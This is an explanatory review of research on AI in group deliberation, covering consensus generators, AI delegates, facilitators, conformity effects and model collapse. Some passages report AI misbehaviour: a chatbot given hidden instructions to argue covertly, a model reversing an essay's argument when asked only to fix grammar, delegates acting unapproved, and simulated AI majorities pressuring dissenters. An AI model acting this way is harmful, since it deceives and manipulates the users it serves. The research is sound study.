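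Tessler and colleagues looked for signs that the AI mediator had pushed people towards the majority view. Groups that saw more statements leaning towards that view did not reliably move further towards it. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the procedure matters more than the AI.

They repeated the process with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. On five of the questions, there was some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, turning a minority position into a narrow majority one. Opinion on Brexit did not change. Which way the machine's statements leaned did not reliably predict these shifts, though with so few groups the test could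 have missed a modest effect.

All these groups were small. Tessler and colleagues caution that statements meant to win the endorsement of thousands of people might be short and bland. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, writing a statement for each table, then combining the statements of ten tables at a time. The seating could matter a great deal to a minority. If 100 residents share a view, placing one at each table leaves each of them outnumbered nine to one, while seating them together at ten tables gives their view ten unanimous statements at the start. Nobody has tested how minorities do under this arrangement.

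### Several statements instead of one

A group that doesn't need a single text can publish several. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to do this. According to *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the method combines voting rules with a model's predictions of what each person would support, and produces a list of statements that represents the group.

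Suppose 100 residents get five statements, each representing 20 people. The model looks for a statement that a group of 20 residents would all rate as highly as possible, and the software assigns it to them. The process repeats with the remaining residents until everyone has a statement. This guarantees, for example, that no 20 residents would all rate some other statement at least 4 out of 5 while all rating their assigned statements below 4. If 40 residents share the older patients' objection to the kidney rule, about two of the five statements must satisfy them. In a ranked vote for a single statement, the other 60 could outvote them every time.

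A view that only 15 residents hold has no such guarantee. The proof also assumes that the model finds the best statements and predicts people's ratings correctly, so the method can fail people whose opinions the model predicts wrongly, as the Habermas Machine can. A list of statements also doesn't settle which patients get the kidneys, so it is more useful for telling a hospital board what people think before the board chooses a rule.

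### Delegates that deliberate for people

All these methods need people to write about each question, and the Habermas Machine also needs them to read and rank drafts. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website where AI delegates do this work. A delegate interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It regularly checks the open deliberations and joins those it judges its notes sufficient for. It then writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the proposed group statements and sometimes proposes another. The user can edit any of this later but doesn't have to approve it first. The Schulze method picks the winning statement. When the paper was written, the site had 159 delegates, which had given 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations.

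There is no direct evidence that these opinions were accurate. A direct test would be to ask users for their own opinion on a question before showing them what their delegate had written. Low and colleagues instead measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, since delegates that represent different people should write different things.

| How the opinion was produced | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
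|---|---|---|
| Delegate working from its notes | 0.745 | 766 |
| Delegate run by the user on other software | 0.747 | 107 |
| Delegate that had interviewed the user on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that delegates wrote from their notes began with "Technical safety governance is". Delegates with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. When the notes don't cover a topic, the delegate probably gives the model's typical answer, which would remove unusual views before the vote. The comparison with opinions from topic interviews is weak, because it includes only 33 of them and people who ask for an interview may have more distinctive views to begin with.

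Only 8 of the 91 users whose delegates ran on the site's own software ever revised one of their delegate's opinions, even though the site emails them weekly asking them to review one of its actions. The others may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. Correcting the notes affects only future opinions, so a user whose delegate has repeated a mistake in 20 deliberations has to fix each opinion separately.

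It is also unclear whether the winning statements represent the delegates. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement across ten deliberations. Two language models judged which statements each delegate would recognise as its own. According to one judge, a specific proposal written by a single model represented delegates better than a basic summary did in 26% of comparisons; according to the other, it did so in 87%. Both judges ranked the site's own method highest, but with disagreements this large, users would need to confirm the ranking.

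The paper also cites work by Jarrett and colleagues, who define a faithful delegate as one that leads to the same group outcome as the person would have. By this definition, a delegate could drop its user's dissent and still count as faithful. In the kidney example, statement A wins by 3 to 2. If a delegate for one of the two dissenters had ranked A first, A would still have won, but the recorded vote would have been 4 to 1. A test of delegates should therefore compare individual opinions and votes as well as outcomes.

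### Whether agreement is the right goal

Some critics object to the Habermas Machine's purpose, however well it treats minorities. Palomo Hernández argues that its designers misread Habermas, who thought that people in a discussion should be open to agreement but did not expect them to reach it. In a 2022 article, Habermas called consensus "unattainable". On this reading, a decision is legitimate because people have tested one another's claims in public and can reopen the question later.

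The machine's participants write and vote in private, and encounter other people's reasons only in the machine's wording. The procedure always ends with a group statement, so it can't end with a finding that the participants' positions are irreconcilable. Palomo Hernández also objects that a language model and the designers chose the questions, but concedes that participants could choose their own.

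In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whom it includes. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) summarises Volpe's argument as a conflict between optimising for consensus and people's autonomy in working out their views together. Zaghouani also cites Oleart and Palomo Hernández, who argue more broadly that presenting technology as a solution to democracy's problems takes the politics out of them and bypasses the organisations that normally connect citizens to government.

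Tessler and colleagues had partly answered this in their 2024 paper, where they wrote that a group statement need not express a single view and can reflect a wide range of opinions. People may endorse a statement they don't fully agree with as the outcome of a fair process, and the statement may record a "settled disagreement". They also wanted the machine to be one part of a larger process with carefully chosen participants. People may also be more honest when they write in private, because nobody in the group can judge them.

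This reply makes a convincing case that a statement can include disagreement. For example, a statement could say that three members want to count expected years of life and two think this unfair to the old, and all five could endorse it as accurate. The designers are also right that a statement doesn't have to end the debate, because a council or hospital board can always reopen the question. But nothing in the procedure requires the machine to state the disagreement. It searches for the statement people will rank highest, and a vaguer one that hides the conflict may rank higher. The reply also doesn't address the lack of direct argument between participants, which matters if deliberation is supposed to let people test their reasons against one another's.

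Zaghouani proposes changes that would make disagreement harder to hide. Every draft would have to include at least one minority criticism and a line listing the remaining conflicts. Software would link each clause to the comments behind it, partly by removing a comment and checking whether the clause changes. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresents them, and members of small groups could make more challenges than others.

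In Zaghouani's example, 12 of 200 people discussing urban transport ask for vehicles that wheelchair users can board, but the draft mentions only "inclusive design". One of the 12 challenges the clause and chooses one of three new versions, and the system logs the change so that auditors can check it. Zaghouani has not tested the proposal with real participants. It would also depend on people reading drafts closely enough to notice what is missing. Most Habermolt users never revised even the opinions written in their own name.

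## How AI affects who is heard and whether people accept the outcome

A fair group statement doesn't guarantee that the people behind it felt heard or will accept the decision. Studies of AI in human groups often combine several effects under a single word such as "participation" or "inclusion", but four of them need separate measures:

- *Share of speech* is how much of the talking each person does. Researchers count messages or words.
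- *Influence* is how far a person changes the group's decision.
- *Felt inclusion* is whether people report that the group heard them.
- *Acceptance* is whether people who opposed a decision still regard it as fair and will go along with it.

A 70-year-old member of the kidney panel could speak as much as everyone else and feel heard, yet fail to change the rule and reject the outcome. A gain in speaking time, influence, feeling heard or acceptance is therefore weak evidence of a gain in any of the others.

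### Dissenting through an AI

People low in a hierarchy often have the most to lose by disagreeing. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI could help them. The researchers split 96 Korean participants into 24 groups of four and randomly assigned three members of each group to be seniors and one to be a junior. They told seniors to protect the company's stability and juniors to prove their worth with bold choices, so the junior usually began in a minority of one. The seniors also decided whether the junior deserved a bonus, though everyone eventually received the same pay.

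Each group made two decisions by text chat, one about whom to promote and one about which contractor to hire. The group used no AI for one decision and one of two AI systems for the other. One system challenged the emerging agreement after every eight messages, usually with a question. The other did the same, but the junior member could also send it private messages, which the AI reworded and posted as its own. Only the junior member knew this was possible. The AI's own counterarguments helped hide which objections came from the junior member, because the others in such a small group would have guessed who sent an anonymous objection.

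The table shows the juniors' average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, and how much they typed.

| | No AI | AI raises its own counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Juniors were more satisfied when the AI made its own arguments, but they felt no safer. When it relayed their views, they typed more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The evidence for increased participation is weaker, because juniors sent no more messages than before and the increase in typing was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Some of the extra text may also have gone to the AI in private. Neither system gave juniors noticeably more influence, as about 80% of the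 decisions still matched what the seniors wanted.

Interviews suggest why relaying the junior's views through the AI backfired. Seniors gave the AI's messages little weight, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This did the junior no harm when the argument was the AI's own, but when seniors ignored a relayed message, the junior knew their own view had been dismissed and could hardly defend it without revealing that they had written it. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes this as a form of invisibility, since the junior got no credit for the message and it carried less weight because it came from an AI.

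Relaying ideas through the AI was also more work for juniors, who had to follow the chat while deciding what to tell the AI, then wait for its next turn. One complained that the AI had put an idea "too formally".

Only 12 juniors used each system, and all were playing a role, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The seniors also didn't know that a person might be behind the AI's messages. They might have taken a message from an unnamed colleague more seriously, but each group had only one junior, so that label would have identified the author. Lee and colleagues suggest letting juniors check the wording and choose the timing, and asking groups to answer each counterargument before they vote. They think a relay might still be worthwhile where open dissent brings severe punishment, but none of these ideas has been tested.

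### When people prefer an AI facilitator

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar gap between experience and influence among equals. Its 879 participants helped divide a real donation of $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, a group of three considered three of the charities. Each member privately proposed a split, the group discussed it by text for five minutes, and each member then privately gave a final split. Groups that agreed more had more say over the donation.

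The first experiment, with 204 people, compared facilitators from three companies. The second, with 675 people, compared having no facilitator with two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One summarised the discussion, and the other asked questions when it detected a problem, such as agreement without reasons.

| Second experiment | No facilitator | Summaries | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from group members per round | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
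| Inequality in messages within the group (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Felt heard (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Satisfied with the outcome (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Neither facilitator reliably increased agreement, but the median group already scored 91 out of 100 for consensus after the first round's discussion, which left little room for improvement. Each person's share of the talking hardly changed either. Yet when people compared the rounds at the end, they preferred having an AI facilitator. They most often praised its summaries or questions, but 90 of those who preferred the summaries and 106 of those who preferred the questions mentioned inclusion. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion".

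When asked straight after each round, people rated themselves no more heard with an AI than without one. The difference appeared only in the reasons they later gave for their preference, which weakens the evidence that AI made them feel more heard.

The feeling could still be accurate despite equal message counts, because a facilitator could restate a quiet member's proposal so that the others consider it, without that member saying any more. To test this, researchers would need to check whether the others responded to each member's points, or whether their final splits moved towards that member's.

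The facilitators changed some of the results. The average share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. Three charities split each budget, so the average share was 33%, and 5.5 points is about a sixth of that.

Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suspect that the facilitators made unusual proposals more prominent by repeating them. Repetition could help a lone member's good idea be heard, but it could also give weight to a number that someone typed without much thought. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, so it needs to be replicated. If the effect is real, a single group could not notice it, because it appears only in averages over many groups.

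### Preparing for a discussion with a chatbot

An AI can also help people prepare and then leave the discussion to them. In Li, Qian and colleagues' *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), 1,173 people in the United States discussed one of three policies in 391 groups of three. The policies were ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people on Medicaid to work, and letting police use live facial recognition in public.

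Before the discussion, each person spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to stay neutral, which asked what they thought, how much of that they knew rather than assumed, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

The researchers scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which rates messages higher when they give reasons, respect counterarguments and look for common ground. Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher than those that had watched the video (d = 0.31). The statistic d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. With a difference of this size, about 62% of the chatbot groups would score above the middle video group. The chatbot groups also scored higher than the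 writing groups (d = 0.27), and the writing groups did no better than the video groups.

Gemma 4 31B both acted as the chatbot and scored the messages, so its scores might have been biased towards the style of argument it had encouraged. This bias probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because people wrote the messages themselves, and checks against another model and human judgments of 108 messages supported the scores.

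The benefit was larger in the 303 groups whose members started on opposing sides (d = 0.38), and there was no clear benefit in the 88 groups whose members did not. This is encouraging for minority members, because a group that gives reasons and answers objections is more likely to weigh their view. But the index doesn't measure how much each person spoke or whose view prevailed.

The chatbot may also have affected how much disagreement remained. During discussion, the gap between a group's most extreme members narrowed by an average of 0.56 points on a seven-point scale in groups that had used the chatbot, compared with 0.37 points in groups that had watched the video. We can't tell from these averages whether the majority or the minority moved. People who used the chatbot didn't change their minds more overall, but they changed them earlier. Before any discussion, 30.1% of them had changed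 their rating of the policy, compared with 17.4% of those who watched the video.

They had also reported understanding their opponents' reasons slightly better, but most such differences between the three conditions had faded by the end. Li and colleagues suggest that the other participants got much the same benefit from the discussion itself.

### When the other participants are AI

AI can put pressure on dissenters by simulating a majority that disagrees with them. *People shift their political opinions to match the room* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which people joined small AI-simulated group chats and often adjusted their stated political opinions to match the dominant viewpoint. *Chat de groupe* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports a sample of 360 Americans.

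The design resembles Asch's, and the result fits the conformity that Franzen and Mader found on political questions. The result concerns what people said, so it doesn't show that they changed their minds privately. But even a temporary change in what people say can distort a consultation. If an organiser or outsider can add AI participants to a chat, people who hold the town's most common view may think they are in the minority and keep quiet.

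The share of AI participants also affects whether a group agrees and whose wording it adopts. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports repeated games in which people and AI agents had to settle on shared descriptions. When agents were a small minority, they adapted to the people and helped them converge. In more evenly mixed groups, agreement became unstable because neither side fully adapted to the other. When agents were the majority, the group again reached strong agreement, but on wording the agents had introduced. People at first resisted expressions they thought came from an AI, then increasingly adopted them as the group settled on them.

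A researcher who measured only consensus would have rated the groups dominated by agents a success and missed that the people in them had lost influence over the result. However, choosing a description is very different from choosing a policy, and agreement on words may be all that anyone wants from such a game.

### Accepting a decision that went the other way

Political scientists use the term *losers' consent* for the willingness of people who don't get their preferred outcome to accept it as legitimate. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty et al., 2026) tested whether hearing from other participants would increase losers' consent. The study asked 181 people in the United States to vote on three proposals: a $30 hourly minimum wage, using race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality, and strongly favouring domestic applicants over foreign ones.

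The trial varied two things. About half the participants first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and their views on work. Separately, about half saw a display of other people's experiences before learning the result. The display charted each interviewed person by an AI's prediction of how strongly they would support the proposal. These participants had to open three profiles, one each with low, medium and high predicted support, where they could read and hear interview excerpts.

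Everyone then saw a decision that went against their own vote. The researchers had arranged this in advance and chose the profiles on the chart so that average support matched the false result.

Compared with people who had neither the interview nor the display, those who saw only the display reported:

- a better understanding of how the decision came about, by 0.77 standard deviations
- more trust in the process, by 0.71
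- more willingness to abide by the decision, by 0.34
- a stronger sense that the process had heard them, by 0.29

The last two effects are less certain and could be due to chance. The display had no detectable effect on people's support for the policies, so they seem to have become more accepting of the decision without being persuaded it was right.

The interview alone made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but had no clear effect on trust. It also weakened the display's effect on trust, which was only about 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53) among people who had given an interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so reacted more negatively when the decision went against them. This matters in practice because the display depends on interviews, and it raised trust least among the people who gave them.

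The comparison condition was also easy to improve on. People who had neither the interview nor the display voted and then saw a decision with almost no explanation, which one of them called "some bull". A page of written arguments from each side might have raised their trust too. The trial can't separate the effect of the recordings from that of the chart. It also doesn't show that either needed AI, though Fulay and colleagues point out that the AI collected over 90 long interviews in two days.

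### People who decline to take part

All these experiments measured people who had agreed to take part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) examined who would want to take part. The study surveyed 1,850 people, chosen to represent German adults, in February 2025. Each read about six tasks in running a public discussion, such as summarising contributions or checking facts, with three randomly assigned to an AI and three to people. They then said how interested they would be in joining and how good they expected the discussion to be.

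Interest was 0.30 points lower and expected quality 0.29 points lower when an AI did the task. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the *AI penalty*. It is fairly small, about 0.15 standard deviations for interest and 0.22 for quality. People disliked AI in several of the roles that its advocates consider most promising, including summarising content and combining opinions. They minded it less for fact-checking, where they rated it about the same as humans.

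The penalty fell mostly on people who saw few benefits and many risks in AI, or who didn't think an AI could have human traits such as a personality or a sense of humour. People with the opposite attitudes showed little or no penalty. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn that this could create a new divide in who takes part, separate from the familiar gaps in education and income. If a city used an AI facilitator for a public discussion on whether to let the police use AI, it might lose some of the strongest opponents before the discussion began, and measuring speaking shares or satisfaction afterwards wouldn't reveal their absence.

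The charity experiments don't contradict this result, even though their participants preferred an AI facilitator. Those participants had used one, whereas the Germans were judging a description, and experience may make people more favourable. But the charity participants had also signed up for paid online research, so their satisfaction is little evidence of how people who would have stayed away would react. Attitudes to AI may have changed since early 2025, and a stated interest in joining is weaker evidence than actual attendance.

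### Whether it is good to raise acceptance alone

In the Korean study, juniors became more satisfied with an AI that left the seniors in control. In the losers' consent trial, people came to trust a result more, though their votes could not affect it. Whether such changes are good depends partly on what people are entitled to expect from a decision.

There is a reasonable case for raising acceptance even when influence stays the same. Every contested vote has losers, and a group can't give one member more influence without reducing someone else's. It owes the losers an equal say and an explanation, and a person who has had both but distrusts the result is making a mistake that better information can correct. On this view, the display helped people by showing them why others disagreed. It didn't require them to give up their own opinion, and most people who accept a decision can still campaign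 to reverse it. One participant in the trial promised to respect the outcome and then asked, "Can I protest it? Can I write letters?" Acceptance also has practical value for decisions like the kidney rule, which can't wait for everyone to agree.

The argument against using AI to make people more content with a decision process is that their distrust is sometimes correct. If a company always does what its seniors want, a dissatisfied junior is right to distrust the process, and an AI that makes the junior more content removes a reason to change the company. Organisers also have an incentive to choose such tools, because improving people's experience is easier than giving up control. Developers may unintentionally add to the problem. Parisi and colleagues point out that preference training could reward AI facilitators that feel effective over those that improve a group's decisions.

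The losers' consent trial partly supports this objection. Its participants had no real influence on the result, but seeing the display still made them more trusting. Higher trust therefore isn't evidence that a process is fair. The participants' lack of influence doesn't discredit the display, since the researchers fixed the result in order to study people who lose.

A better test would show the same display to groups whose votes counted and groups whose votes the organisers ignored, and give both enough information to tell whether their votes counted. If trust rose only where the votes counted, the display would be helping people judge the process. If trust rose equally in both, the display would be making people less able to notice unfair treatment. None of these experiments made that comparison.

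Until someone does, organisers can more reasonably ask people to accept an outcome if they show what the losing side's participation changed. A hospital board could publish the older patients' objections beside the final kidney rule, explain which ones led to amendments and why it rejected the others, and set a date to review the rule. Patients who still thought the rule unfair would then have some basis for judging whether the board had treated them fairly, and a way to challenge the rule if it hadn't.

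## How AI output feeds back into opinion and later training

Experiments on AI in group discussions usually end when the discussion does. But text that people write with AI help can stay online for years, and developers may train later models on it. If one model tends to leave out a view, the next model may see less of that view in its training text, and the one after that less still. This feedback loop has three links:

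1. A model's output changes what people write and think.
2. Their text, and their ratings of models' responses, become training data.
3. The next model learns from those data, and people start using it.

Researchers have observed the first link in experiments with people. For the second, they have measured how much AI text is on the web, but not how much of it developers train on. They have tested the third on small models. They have studied the whole loop only in simulations and in one set of chatbot conversations that gave mixed results.

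### How a small bias could build up

Suppose people hold one of two views, and each new model raises the odds of a view to the power k:

new odds = (old odds)^k

Preference training can amplify a majority among raters. If 40% of texts support a view, its odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. If one round of training raises those odds to the power k = 1.5, they fall to 0.54, a share of 35%. The next model learns from text with that smaller share and reduces it again.

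| Round | k = 1 | k = 1.5 | k = 1.5, but half the text keeps the original mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 40% | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 40% | 29% | 32% |
| 3 | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 4 | 40% | 11% | 28% |
| 5 | 40% | 4% | 27% |

In the last column, the view eventually settles at about 25% instead of disappearing. With k = 1, it stays at 40% on average, though chance can move it in any single run. With k below 1, the two views would drift towards an even split. None of the studies covered here measures k for a real loop, so the table can't predict how fast a view would decline.

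### Writing with AI suggestions

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for leave. Some participants, chosen at random, saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o.

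With AI suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54. A program that guessed the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. On the emails alone, which contain few obvious cultural references, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. The suggestions moved Indian writing towards the Americans' unaided style more than they moved American writing towards the Indians', though both effects were small. Better grammar doesn't explain the change, because errors fell by similar amounts in both groups.

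The first festival GPT-4o suggested to Indian writers was always Christmas. Many wrote about Diwali anyway, but in vaguer terms than people who had no suggestions. One person without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while another with suggestions wrote about family gatherings and "happiness and warmth". Agarwal and colleagues probably overstate how certain the result is, because they treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent when only 118 people had written them.

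AI help can also change a text's argument. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini. Essays by people who relied on it heavily were neutral nearly 70% more often. But the participants chose how much to use it, so people without a firm opinion may have left more of the writing to the model.

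Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021 before ChatGPT was released, and compared the students' own revisions with revisions by three models. The models changed the meaning more and moved different essays in the same direction, even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the point by writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. An AI edit can therefore remove a dissenting argument from a text even though the author hasn't changed their mind.

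### Whether opinions move too

Agarwal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Jakesch et al. in which writing with an opinionated model shifted people's views towards the model's. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use than that writing task. In the study, 3,160 registered voters in three US states used a chatbot built for the research. After four weeks, some participants got a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others kept the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

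Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. For support for a $1,500 monthly payment, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift could be due to chance.

There was rarely an opportunity to make the covert argument, and about 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. Even among those who did encounter it, views shifted by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument. People also rated the covert version as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

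These results suggest that a company would struggle to shift opinion on one policy by secretly changing its chatbot's instructions. They are weaker evidence about the feedback loop, because the chatbot argued against each person's own view and so pushed people in different directions. A model that leaves out the same views for everyone would push in one direction, on many subjects, without making any argument that users could notice. Velez and colleagues measured the large effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, so it may also fade. In a separate test, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that praised it, and the effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations within three weeks.

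### How much AI text could reach the next model

The public web is the largest source of training text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The paper estimates that by August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited, and that this share was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year. The estimated share was 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% on the most central ones, such as Wikimedia's.

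Estimates of how common AI writing is depend on the method. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found signs of AI writing on about 9% of .com pages and 1% of .edu and .gov pages early in the year. Pew reported what one detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for detectors' mistakes.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examined only new websites and classified about 35% of them as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. These sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were. Sites were also more similar overall in months with more AI text, but the study found no reliable sign that writing styles were becoming uniform or that factual accuracy was declining. The similarity in meaning may partly reflect subject matter. If companies use AI mostly for product pages,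 those pages will resemble one another whatever opinions their owners hold.

Developers filter web text before training, so these shares don't show how much AI text a new model learns from. There is even less evidence on ratings. Regular users might come to prefer the answers chatbots usually give and rate them higher, but none of these studies tested that. The closest evidence comes from academic peer review. Abdulhai and colleagues report that AI had written or heavily edited 21% of the reviews at a leading AI conference, and that AI-written reviews gave scores one point higher on average. This shows that a rating submitted by a person may partly come from a model, although these scores weren't training data.

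### What happens when models learn from models

*Model collapse* is the damage that builds up when each model trains on the output of the one before. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed that rare content disappears first because a limited sample can miss it. If 1% of texts express a view, a random sample of 100 texts has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including none that express it. A model that perfectly copies such a sample will never produce the view, so models trained on its output can't learn it.

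Even when k = 1 and nothing favours the majority, one view eventually takes over if each model copies a finite sample of the last one's output. Each view's chance of taking over equals its starting share. With two views, one that starts at 40% has a 40% chance of reaching 100% and a 60% chance of vanishing. Its average share over many runs stays at 40%, but every run ends with a single view. Real training sets are much larger than 100 texts, so chance alone would take much longer to remove a view.

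Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly retrained OPT-125m, a very small language model, on its own output, and its performance fell. When they kept 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that such experiments were too pessimistic because new text on the web adds to old text instead of replacing it. They trained small language models on simple children's stories. Error rose from round to round when they replaced the earlier data with each model's output, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to the original stories.

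They also explained the difference mathematically for a much simpler model. When new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. When data accumulate, the new data in round i are only 1/i of the total, and the error they add shrinks in proportion to 1/i². The total error then stays bounded, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64.

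A limit on average error doesn't guarantee that rare content survives. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test with a model that generates pictures of faces, accumulating data preserved major differences such as gender, but details like glasses seemed to disappear. Researchers also disagree about the remedy. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites several studies in which accumulating data prevented complete collapse, along with one in which feedback loops did the most damage to minority groups' representation. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Dohmatob et al. in which collapse persisted even when models were trained on a mix of real and synthetic data.

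Original data can also protect only the views they contain. An archive from before 2022 includes decades of argument about abortion but none about a dispute that began last year. For that dispute, the protection would have to come from what people write now, and they write some of it with AI help.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) tried to study the whole feedback loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They use *lock-in* to mean that a set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives nearly or completely vanish. They hypothesize that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs.

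In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 users estimate an unknown number. Users take imperfect measurements in every round and tell the AI what they believe. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Users treat the report as independent evidence, although it already includes what they told the AI. The AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. Lock-in occurs when:

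(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

For each unit of confidence the AI expresses, each of the N − 1 users adds λ₂ of it to their own, and the AI then adds λ₁ of each user's share back to its own. With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, 0.81 units return to the AI, so the feedback shrinks each round and the measurements lead everyone to the truth. With both weights at 0.11, 1.21 units return. The feedback then grows faster than new evidence arrives, and the group becomes ever more certain of an estimate that rests largely on early measurements.

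Qiu and colleagues prove that such a group has no chance of settling on exactly the right number. The proof doesn't establish how far off the group will be, so even a tiny error counts as a false belief. They acknowledge that people can check facts and may trust a report less when it combines the opinions of a very large group.

Next, they simulated the loop with 100 GPT-4.1-nano agents, whose starting opinions came from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, another copy of the model combined all the opinions into one view, and the agents updated their own opinions after reading it. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for young people, the agents ended up close together near one end of the scale. But the prompts specified how far the agents should trust the combined view, and simulated groups often agree more than people do. The simulation also involved no retraining.

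The evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' own messages. On their main measure, variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards after each of three version changes, as the hypothesis predicts. When they followed the most active users individually, all six of their measures pointed to a decline after new versions, but only two were statistically reliable.

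Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. A new version of a chatbot may change what people use it for, and a narrower range of concepts in their messages doesn't show that their opinions have narrowed.

Personalised models might keep people from converging on one view. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) works out mathematically when writers who use a model settle on one shared norm and when each settles on a separate one. The outcome depends partly on whether they use the same model. Qiu and colleagues object that personalisation only shrinks the echo chamber to a single user. Personalisation could preserve disagreement between people while making each of them less likely to hear opposing views.

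### Whether models' answers are becoming narrower

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, found that newer models gave more varied answers than older ones in most cases. If the feedback loop were already strong, newer models' answers should be less varied. The researchers gave 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics. They then used software to split the answers into 70 million claims and group those with the same meaning.

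Their score, Hill-Shannon diversity, is e raised to the power of the entropy of the claims. It gives the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied. Four equally common claims score 4, but if one claim makes up 97% and three others 1% each, the score is about 1.2.

Diversity rose over the three years in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI families, but not in Qwen. Every model still scored below a simple baseline, the top 40 Google results for each topic. Those results scored 3,110, 18.7% more than the best model, GPT-5, which scored 2,621. Larger models gave less varied claims than smaller ones, and letting models draw on search results increased variety. Wright and colleagues warn that this benefit could disappear if AI text comes to dominate search results.

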